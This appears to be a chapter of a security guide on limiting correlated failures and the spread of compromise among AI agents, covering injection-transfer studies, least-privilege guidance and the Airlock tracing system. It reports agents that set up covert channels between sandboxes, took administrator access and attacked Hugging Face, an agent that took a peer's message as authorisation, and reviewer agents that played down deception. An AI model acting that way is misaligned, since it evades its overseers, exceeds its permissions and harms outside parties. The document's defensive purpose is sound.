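| 1 | 1% | 100% |

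With *r* = 0.3, the harm is about 31 times as likely as it would be if the agents were independent, though still less than a third as likely as with a single agent. In the database example, the expected loss with two agents rises from $2,700 to about $16,900, still well below $50,000.

Correlation also reduces the benefit of better models. If training cuts *p* by a factor of 10 and the failures are independent, the chance of a double failure falls by a factor of 100. With *r* = 0.3, it falls only by a factor of about 10, because almost all of the remaining risk comes from the term *rp*.

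Adding more agents does not protect against a cause of failure that affects all of them. Suppose an attacker has a 0.2 percent chance each year of stealing an administrator account that controls all four agents. The yearly chance of losing all four systems is then at least 0.2 percent, so the figure of one in 100 million no longer applies.

### Shared causes of failure

Under Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least common mechanism, designers should minimise any mechanism that several users share and all depend on, since a flaw in it can harm every user. In a group of agents, the shared mechanism may be the model they run on.

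| Shared by the agents | How they fail together | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The same planted text or difficult case misleads all of them | A different model for checking, or an ordinary program |
| Credential | Whoever steals it can act as any of them | A separate identity and key for each agent |
| Instructions | An error in a common template gives all of them the same wrong rule | Separately written checks |
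| Orchestrator (the main agent that assigns the work) | It gives every agent a harmful task | Limits on each agent that the orchestrator cannot change |
| Administrator | One stolen or misused account changes every agent's settings | Different administrators, or two signatures |

A check that looks independent can miss errors in shared definitions. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026) describes software that used two separate routes to verify a catalogue of satellites. Both routes imported the same definitions, so an error in them passed both checks. This single case doesn't show how common the problem is, but a company can check its own systems for the same structure. If the proposer and the program that tests its corrections both read the list of supported database formats from one file, the test can miss an error in that file.

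Separate identities are the easiest of these remedies to set up. In Claude Cowork, for example, Anthropic gives each session its own token with reduced permissions, which can be revoked without revoking the user's own token. If each agent has its own key, a company can cut off a compromised proposer while the executor keeps working.

### Whether different models fail together

Using different models may reduce the correlation between agents' failures without eliminating it. Software engineers tried something similar by having separate teams write the same program, hoping their mistakes would differ. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (2026) recounts an experiment by Knight and Leveson, which showed that separately written versions can still fail together.

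Language models share many of their mistakes too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies. This makes it harder to find two agents that are both strong and independent.

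Kim and colleagues had some models grade others and found that the graders overrated models less accurate than themselves, because a grader marks a wrong answer as correct if it makes the same mistake itself. An agent that reviews another agent's proposed repair could approve a faulty one for the same reason.

The company that developed a model is a poor guide to which models to combine. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models on ten benchmarks. They measured similarity by how much space a compression program could save by storing two models' texts together, after correcting for the characters the texts used. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance, shared failure averaged 0.167 among the most similar pairs and 0.086 among the least similar. Choosing dissimilar models therefore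 roughly halved shared failure above chance but did not eliminate it. Similarity in the meaning of the models' answers made almost no difference.

In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) measured failed tasks rather than wrong test answers. They had one agent pass work to another in 18,000 tasks and scored both agents with fixed rules. When both ran the same model, they failed together in 90.0 percent of the tasks in which either failed, and their failures had a correlation of 0.916. Changing one agent's model reduced the association significantly. Choosing the new model from another vendor did not reliably reduce it further, and agents with models from different vendors still failed together in 79 percent of the tasks in which either failed.

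These figures probably overstate the correlation between two agents that work separately, because the second agent here had to work with the first one's output. The agents also failed often, on more than a third of the tasks in some conditions, so 0.916 is not a suitable value in the formula for an agent that fails once in a hundred years. In a smaller test with a much stronger first model from another company, failures were rarer, and the published counts give a correlation of about 0.53. This estimate rests on only 33 joint failures, but it suggests that *r* = 0.3 is not an extreme assumption.

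The most direct evidence on compromise comes from a prompt-injection competition. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) collected 8,648 successful attacks on 13 models and tried a selection of them on the other models. The 44 selected attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, succeeded against the others 44 to 81 percent of the time. None of the selected attacks on one of the weakest models worked on Opus 4.5.

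Attacks do not always succeed twice, even against the same model. When the researchers repeated attacks that had worked on the more resistant models, at least half succeeded again, so some of the transfer rates are close to the success rate of a second attempt on the same model. Participants could adapt an attack that had worked on one model to another, which may have inflated the transfer rates. The models are also older than those in use now.

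If the pattern holds for newer models, an attacker who can deceive a strong proposer will often also deceive a weaker approver. Using the strong model as the approver protects better, because most attacks that work on a weak proposer will fail against it. But a weak model would then write the company's corrections, and the company might get more protection by using the strong model for both and having an ordinary program or a person do the approving.

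Mixing models still helps against ordinary errors. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment in which a majority vote among three versions of agent-written programs cut average failures from about 387 to 131. In another experiment, combining models improved reliability by less than half as much as it would if the models failed independently. It makes sense to measure how often a particular pair of models fails together on the company's own tasks, and to measure again whenever either model changes.

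### Separate evidence for the checker

Two agents with different models will still make the same mistake if they rely on the same false information. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) simulates three reviewers who approve a change if two of them agree. When all three relied on one faulty source, they approved unsafe changes in 97.3 percent of cases. Using different models with the same source reduced this to 96.8 percent, while giving the reviewers separate sources reduced it to 6.72 percent. The reviewers' failures were programmed into the simulation, so these numbers don't predict how real agents would perform, but the mechanism is plausible. Reviewers with separate sources also disagreed much more often, which could alert a person to the fault.

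*Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) applies the same reasoning to software tests. An agent that misunderstands what a program should do may write both a faulty program and tests that the faulty program passes. Having a second agent write the tests reduces this risk only if that agent does not pick up the same misunderstanding, for instance from reading the first agent's code or explanation beforehand. Whether two copies of one model can be independent enough under these conditions is still an open question.

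In the release-repair system, giving agents separate evidence conflicts with protecting them from prompt injection. The reader keeps the raw logs away from the proposer, so planted text reaches fewer agents. But if the approver also sees only the reader's report, one false diagnosis misleads both the proposer and the approver. The approver needs evidence that did not come through the reader, such as the deployment history and a direct measurement of the service's error rate. Both consist mainly of numbers and version names, which leave an attacker little room to insert instructions.

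### What the six security agencies recommend

The Australian Signals Directorate and its five partner agencies call strict least privilege critical because an agent's privileges directly determine how much risk it can introduce. They describe a purchasing agent with broad access to a company's financial systems, e-mail and contracts. The company reviews these permissions only once, when it introduces the agent. An attacker later takes over one of the agent's minor tools and can then change contracts and approve payments. The log looks legitimate because every action is recorded under the trusted agent's identity.

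To prevent this, the agencies recommend giving each agent only the access its task needs and checking its authority at every request, since a decision made at start-up may become out of date. Privileged actions should use credentials issued only when needed. Each agent should have its own cryptographic identity in a register of approved agents, and systems should refuse any agent or key not in the register.

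The agencies suggest separating duties by defining roles such as "Orchestrator", "Reader" and "Actuator", with clear boundaries and an expiry date for any authority that one agent passes to another. The reader and the executor in the release-repair system already match two of these roles. The agencies also advise putting high-risk agents in separate domains, denying them write access to logs, and holding any request to delete a log until a person approves it.

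The agencies recommend that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a person also approve those with high stakes. The evidence on correlated failure suggests caution about relying on agents alone for moderate stakes, because three copies of one model that read the same report provide much less than three independent opinions. The company should therefore require at least one approver that has separate evidence or is an ordinary program applying fixed rules.

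The guidance is based on the agencies' judgement and on hypothetical scenarios, and does not measure how much each control reduces losses. The agencies note that security practices and evaluation methods for agents are still immature, and advise companies to prioritise reversibility and containment over efficiency until they mature.

### Dividing ownership between teams

A person who can change every credential and role can undo the separation between them. In the release-repair system, the release engineers could own the reader and the proposer, while the team that runs the deployment system owns the executor and its approval rules. The security team would own the log, and the database team would own the backups. An administrator in any one team could then damage that team's part but could not, for example, both release harmful code and delete the record of it.

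The split should also cover the access that recovery depends on. Jarmak warns that a recovery procedure can pass its test while depending on credentials that, if compromised, would destroy the recovery path. If the database team restores backups by signing in through an account system that the release engineers administer, an attacker who takes over that system can lock the database team out. Disabling every account that the release engineers control and then trying to restore a backup would reveal this dependence.

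A company with five engineers is too small for four teams, but it can still keep its backups with an outside supplier, under an account that nobody uses for daily work and that two people must unlock together. It can also have one engineer administer the agent and another administer the log. These two may well trust each other too much to check carefully, but an attacker would still have to take over two accounts instead of one.

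### Hand-offs, cost and unclear responsibility

Splitting an agent into sub-agents adds hand-offs, each of which takes time and can lose information. If each hand-off preserves everything important 98 percent of the time, three in a row do so about 94 percent of the time. Surapani and colleagues point out that each sub-agent may also bring its own hidden instructions, memory and credentials, which somebody has to manage.

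The six agencies' own scenarios support this objection. In one, a small flaw makes planning, retrieval and execution agents repeatedly pass unclear tasks to each other until the system runs short of computing resources. In another, several agents approve an incorrect payment. Each agent handles only a small part of the decision and the logs are scattered, so nobody can establish which agent or design choice caused the error, or who is responsible.

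Better organisation can solve much of the responsibility problem. The agencies recommend keeping a single log of everything the agents send each other and clearly assigning responsibility for errors. In the release-repair system, one engineer should answer for each repair as a whole, each team should answer for the part it controls, and every part should record its actions under the same task number. This can make responsibility clearer than it would be with a single agent using a shared account.

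Delays are harder to avoid, so the company should compare their cost with the benefit of each split. If extra hand-offs delay the repair of 20 outages a year by two minutes each, and each minute costs $1,000, the delays cost $40,000 a year. In the earlier example, separating the live database from its backups saved about $33,000 a year at a correlation of 0.3, so that split would not be worth $40,000 in delays.

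But separating the backups doesn't delay repairs, because repairs never use them. The company should start with splits like this, which remove powers the agent doesn't need or protect the means of recovery. Separating the proposer from the executor adds little delay if a person has to approve the release anyway. Separating the reader from the proposer adds a hand-off to every repair, so it is worthwhile mainly if outsiders can easily put text into the logs. Otherwise, a single agent that reads and proposes but can't release anything may be better.

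## How damage spreads between separated agents

Dividing the release-repair agent into a reader, a proposer and an executor limits what each part may do, but the parts still have to exchange information. Suppose the reader attributes a failure to the latest release of the checkout service when the fault is in the payment service. The proposer requests a rollback of the checkout service, an engineer who has seen the reader's report approves it, and the executor carries it out. Both services now have problems, although every credential was valid and no part exceeded its permissions.

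Bad data can spread between agents through shared files, messages and the memory that agents keep between tasks, and it can reach agents nobody had considered. After the February 2026 exercise in which a routine-looking prompt led Claude to steal login keys, Anthropic's staff posted the prompt in the company's chat to discuss it. Someone pointed out that some internal agents read that chat, so the staff added distinctive text to the thread that would let them notice if an agent picked it up.

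Memory makes the problem last longer. Anthropic warns that an instruction planted in an agent's memory or settings loads again every time the agent starts. If the reader saved its false diagnosis to a shared memory, the diagnosis could still mislead the proposer weeks after an engineer corrected the original report.

### Agents that only pass the problem on

An agent with no dangerous permissions can pass bad data to one that has them. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, describes a hypothetical company that uses the same agent on laptops, test machines and cloud systems. A shared memory entry contains a dormant instruction, and a later e-mail activates it. Agents that can only draft text can pass the instruction to others that hold credentials for code or backups. Deleting the e-mail leaves the memory entry in place, and blocking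 one destructive action does not stop an agent from forwarding the instruction.

Compromise spreads between agents by the same arithmetic as an infectious disease. Suppose there are two groups, and each compromised agent compromises on average 0.6 others in its own group and 0.5 in the other. If the groups were isolated from each other, the spread would die out, because 100 compromised agents would lead to 60 more, then 36. With the groups connected, each compromised agent leads to an average of 1.1 more, so each round is 10 percent larger than the last.

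Matsuoka's example has a growth factor of 1.092, which falls to 0.381 with better isolation and controls on what agents store. Both numbers illustrate the mechanism and were not measured on real systems. As of early August 2026, Matsuoka had found no public record of an attack that followed the whole scenario. Still, a company that lists only its powerful agents when it looks for routes of attack will miss the less powerful agents that supply their input.

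### Misplaced trust in a sub-agent's report

When a sub-agent summarises outside text, the main agent may trust the summary too much because, as Anthropic puts it, the output came from "us". For example, a claim in a crash log plainly comes from outside, but it looks like an internal finding once the sub-agent repeats it in its report.

METR had trouble with such reports when it investigated the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. It had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens (short pieces of text) long, and gave most of the reading to AI agents that often managed sub-agents. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains that these readers often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they read. In one case, a reader failed to make clear that an agent's behaviour had been malicious and deceptive.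 A second reader then suggested that the first had overstated the concern, because other agents had approved the action.

METR saw no evidence that either reader had deliberately misled it but could not rule this out, so it suspects that its own account may be too charitable to the agents. The evidence on correlated failure suggests that asking another copy of the same model to check a report is weak protection.

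The release-repair system can reduce this risk by keeping a label on any information that came from outsiders, however many agents have summarised it since. The fixed fields in the reader's report keep out most planted instructions, but a false version number can still get through. The runtime should therefore check that number against the deployment history before anyone acts on it.

Agents can also mistake another agent's message for permission. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that recognised that Hugging Face was outside its task and paused. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which the first agent treated as authorisation, and it continued. A runtime can prevent this only if it accepts approvals solely from the approval service and ignores claims of approval in messages.

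### The shared channel at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. It started tens of thousands of agents in separate sandboxes and intended them to work alone. But the agents could all reach the same internal store of software packages, and earlier agents had used a shared credential for that store to leave each other messages.

According to METR, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. They seem to have joined mainly to learn how the tests were scored. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that traced back to a single coordinating agent. Of the 533 agents that were on the message board well before the attack, over 90 percent took part. OpenAI reports that some agents refused, so contact with the board did not always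 change an agent's behaviour.

OpenAI had several chances to notice the channel before the attack.

| Date | What OpenAI noticed | Response | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | One agent's use of a message board, and forbidden internet access | None reported | The board |
| 27 June | An alert that led staff to a test run using the store as a message board | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop | The run and the board |
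| 5 July | An outage, and signs that agents had gained administrator access to the store | Staff took the store offline, revoked credentials and rebuilt it | The unsolved tasks, the models, and a way to leave messages |
| 19 July | Unusual use of the store's credentials | Staff began stopping all ExploitGym runs | One version of the model family, which staff found on 29 July |

The rebuild wiped the message board, but only as a side effect. The tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day newly started agents had created another board. The July response removed the shared credential from new runs and fixed the weakness that had given agents administrator access. It did not address the communication between supposedly isolated agents.

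People at OpenAI had already seen this communication in late May and on 27 June, but OpenAI's technical report states that the leaders of the July response did not know that the board existed or what the messages signified. A log of warnings does little good if the people deciding whether to restart don't read it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes the company's concession that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", though OpenAI wrote "should have" in its own summary.

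The conditions that led agents to look for help also remained after the rebuild. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the board. OpenAI had also trained the main model while agents were using the earlier board, and deleting the messages could not remove what the model had learned. OpenAI believes this training reinforced the use of improvised channels and probably made the idea of using the store more obvious.

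On 19 July, after the attack, agents running a different model found material that earlier agents had left in the store and used it to regain administrator access. OpenAI then disabled 311 sections of the store that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company did not know about the breach until a week after it happened.

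METR could not examine OpenAI's handling of the incident because the agreed scope excluded it, so the explanation of why the July response fell short comes from OpenAI alone. METR did confirm, from its own reading of the messages and transcripts, that agents in separate sandboxes were working together through a shared service.

### How Airlock traces bad data

Once other agents have read a bad message, stopping its sender is too late to prevent the spread, and stopping every agent also halts unaffected work. *AIRLOCK* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tries to halt only the work the bad data has reached.

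Its lower layer controls permissions. A control program on each computer starts tasks, passes messages and sends commands to devices, so the agents never hold the device credentials. Tasks that start other tasks form a tree, in which permissions can only narrow from parent to child, as in *Bounded Agents*.

The upper layer keeps a separate graph of which tasks read what. If a task reads a file that another task wrote, the graph gains an arrow from the writer to the reader, even if the two are on different branches of the tree. Later turns in a conversation also connect to earlier ones because they share the same memory.

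When an alert names a faulty output, Airlock marks it as tainted and follows the arrows forward. A task *v* becomes tainted if it used something from a tainted source *u* after *u* became tainted:

*t*<sub>taint</sub>(*u*) ≤ *t*<sub>use</sub>(*u* → *v*)

Suppose the release-repair system's reader writes a correct report at 14:00 and a false one at 15:00. A repair based on the correct report is unaffected. A proposer that reads the false report at 15:05 is tainted, and so is the rollback request it writes at 15:10. Airlock assumes that a task used every input it received unless the task declares which ones it used.

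By default, Airlock then imposes a full quarantine, pausing every tainted task and blocking everything those tasks were about to send. It can instead make a selective cut. For this, it looks for a set of switches that separates tainted work from the actions the operator wants to protect, while interrupting as little healthy work as possible. For example, Airlock might withdraw an assistant's permission to control lamps but let it continue to answer questions.

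The selective cut also has to account for time. Airlock counts on a switch only if

*t*<sub>now</sub> + β + *L* < *d*

where β is an allowance for planning, *L* is the expected delay before the switch takes effect, and *d* is the earliest time at which the harmful action could happen. With the standard values of 0.05 and 0.4 seconds, a switch cannot be relied on to stop a command due in 0.3 seconds.

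Agents keep working while Airlock makes this calculation, so Airlock blocks first and places extra holds where the timing is tight. It releases the holds it does not need only after the affected computers have confirmed the blocks and the controller has received their log entries up to that point.

Zhan and colleagues prove that no tainted work can cause a protected action after the confirmation. At that point, the blocks separate all tainted work from the protected systems. Any new message or command from the tainted side starts out blocked, and Airlock removes a block only if the remaining blocks still maintain the separation, so no later step can open a route to the protected systems. The proof does not cover actions between the alert and the confirmation, a gap with a median of 0.18 seconds in the main tests.

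### The smart-home experiment

The clearest test used a small smart-home service with three agents. A planner supplied a device schedule, which an assistant used to answer requests and control a desk lamp. An automation agent controlled two other devices without reading the schedule. Zhan and colleagues put a wrong entry in the schedule and raised an alert either before the assistant read it or 15 seconds after the assistant started work. They ran each strategy five times for each alert time.

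By the late alert, the assistant had typically sent seven bad lamp commands, which no strategy could undo. Another 13 were still preventable, the first of which came 7.6 seconds after the alert. The table gives averages per run from the late alert onwards.

| Response | Bad lamp commands | Answers affected by the bad schedule | Automation commands that still ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| No response | 13 | 33 | 10 |
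| Reject the faulty schedule | 13 | 33 | 10 |
| Stop the whole team | 0 | 0, because the assistant was off | 10 |
| Block all device commands | 0 | 33 | 0 |
| Trace, then full quarantine | 0 | 0, because the assistant was paused | 10 |
| Trace, then selective cut | 0 | 32.6 | 10 |

Rejecting the schedule achieved nothing because the assistant already had the wrong entry in its memory. Blocking all device commands and tracing both protected the lamp, but blocking also disabled the automation agent, which had not caused the error, while tracing left it running.

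Stopping the team also left the automation running, since the automation agent was not part of that team, so full quarantine did no better than a team stop in this test. The selective cut kept the assistant available, but the bad schedule affected all of its answers. An operator might well prefer a switched-off assistant to one that gives wrong answers.

With the early alert, rejecting the schedule before the assistant read it was both the simplest response and the best, keeping all 45 answers correct in every run. Both forms of Airlock prevented the bad lamp commands, but they blocked the assistant's first read of the schedule in only one run out of five, so on average only nine answers were correct. A company should therefore withdraw a faulty file immediately and trace its readers afterwards, because the trace may be unnecessary.

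### Tests with language models and larger groups

A second experiment shows the benefit of a selective cut more clearly. Language models prepared three meeting rooms and a lobby from a shared calendar. Zhan and colleagues scored 161 runs, most of which included a corrupted booking, across six combinations of models. Whenever a booking was corrupted, the model that read it accepted it. With no containment, runs using the model Qwen produced 60 wrong lamp commands and announcements after the alert. With either form of Airlock, there were none, whichever models were used.

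When the bad booking reached the main planner, full quarantine left all six user questions unanswered. The selective cut let the assistant answer five correctly, and only the question about the affected room went wrong. Keeping the assistant running was worthwhile here because it still had useful work that did not depend on the bad data.

The team also compared Airlock with the controls in existing agent software. In A2A, Google's protocol for connecting agents, cancelling the faulty agent prevented all further harm in only 12 of 42 runs. Cancelling everything prevented it in all 42 but saved none of the work at risk. Airlock also prevented it in all 42, and saved a median of 83 percent of that work with full quarantine and 100 percent with the selective cut.

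Another option is to go back to an earlier saved state. LangGraph, a framework for building agents, prevented further harm this way in all 18 runs, but had to repeat most of the work. It also repeated 25 actions outside the system, which is harmless for a lamp command but not for a payment or a customer e-mail.

### What Airlock takes for granted

In the main tests, the alert always named the true source of the fault. Airlock's own detectors for agents that exceed their permissions or resource limits caught 35 of 36 such faults. A false schedule involves neither violation, so someone or something else has to notice the error.

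Real alerts often identify only a symptom, such as a lamp in the wrong state. In 36 runs with such alerts, Airlock ranked the symptom as the most likely source and the true source second. When it started from the top candidate alone, it prevented further harm in 27 runs. It failed to do so in the other nine, where a bad main plan had also misled other branches.

The faults also did not adapt to Airlock, and every relevant message and action had to pass through its control programs. Neither condition would have held at OpenAI, where the agents looked for new channels and sent messages through a service that OpenAI had not intended for that purpose. Zhan and colleagues cite that incident as a motivation, but their experiments do not show that Airlock would have contained it.

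Tracing can also mark too much. In a trial with three commercial coding agents, three outdated pieces of text led Airlock to mark 11 of 22 entries on the agents' shared board as tainted, because Airlock records what an agent was exposed to, not what influenced it. Airlock also doesn't clean an agent's memory, so a paused assistant that resumes with the same memory will still have the wrong schedule.

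The prototype does not yet work for large groups. With 63 agents, log entries took roughly 30 to 90 seconds to reach the central controller, and only one of 22 runs avoided further harm. However, the software never wrongly reported that the problem was contained or released a hold too early. A group the size of OpenAI's would need a much faster way to collect the logs.

### What tracing requires of the log

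This kind of search requires a log of what each agent read as well as what it did. The log must identify the exact version read, since the 14:00 report may be sound and the 15:00 report false. The sample log entry for the release-repair agent already lists what the agent read before acting, with hashes that identify each version. Logs must also record what agents read from shared memory, messages and any service where one agent can leave text for another.

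Each agent also needs its own identity on these services. If many agents share one credential, as at OpenAI's package store, the company may have to treat all of them as affected.

The entries must also arrive quickly. Comparing logs nightly is enough to find an unrecorded rollback, but not to stop a lamp command due in 7.6 seconds. For the release-repair agent, the company could send records of reads to a central index within a second or so and run the slower checks overnight.

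A company can test the index by putting a harmless marked sentence in a crash log, much as Anthropic did in its chat, and searching for every agent that reads it. If the sentence reaches an agent that the index does not list, the company has found a channel it was not recording.

### Stop switches for agents, groups and credentials

Tracing a faulty output is useful only if the company can stop the work it has affected. Zhan and colleagues reviewed seven agent frameworks and protocols and found that none tracks which agents have read a faulty output or acts on those agents. In several of them, a request to cancel may also fail to stop work already under way. The release-repair system therefore needs its own switches, outside the agents, for stopping work.

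| Switch | Example | What it leaves running |
|---|---|---|
| One task or agent | Pause the proposer that read the false report | Other repairs |
| A group | Stop every agent on one task, or every agent that uses one model | Unrelated groups |
| A credential | Cancel the executor's permission to deploy | The agents' ability to read and report |
| A shared item | Withdraw the false report so that no further agent can read it | Agents that have not read it |

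Airlock can release a held task or message, but it cannot restore a cancelled credential. When the cause is unclear, a hold is the better first step, because an engineer can lift it if the alarm proves false. If an attacker may have copied a credential, the company should cancel it at once.

Group switches matter most when the company does not know how agents are communicating. The graph is then incomplete, so a selective stop could miss affected agents. The company should stop every agent that shares the suspect service, then restart those it can clear. This interrupts more healthy agents than tracing would, but it does not require a record of every channel.

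OpenAI is now building tools that can stop test runs by type of work, type of agent or task. For the most severe alerts, it also expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Under this rule, the default on 27 June would have been to pause the run, which instead continued. A 30-minute limit suits an attack that builds up over days but is too slow for an agent that can do its damage in seconds, so OpenAI is working towards automatic shutdown for severe cases.

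Restarting agents needs as much care as stopping them. Before the release-repair agents resume, an engineer should remove the false report from every shared file and memory, cancel any credentials the agents may have exposed, and check that no copy of an agent is still running. The engineer should also find out why the reader made the mistake, since a fresh copy would probably make it again when given the same crash log. The first agents to restart should work on a test copy of the service, under closer monitoring than usual.
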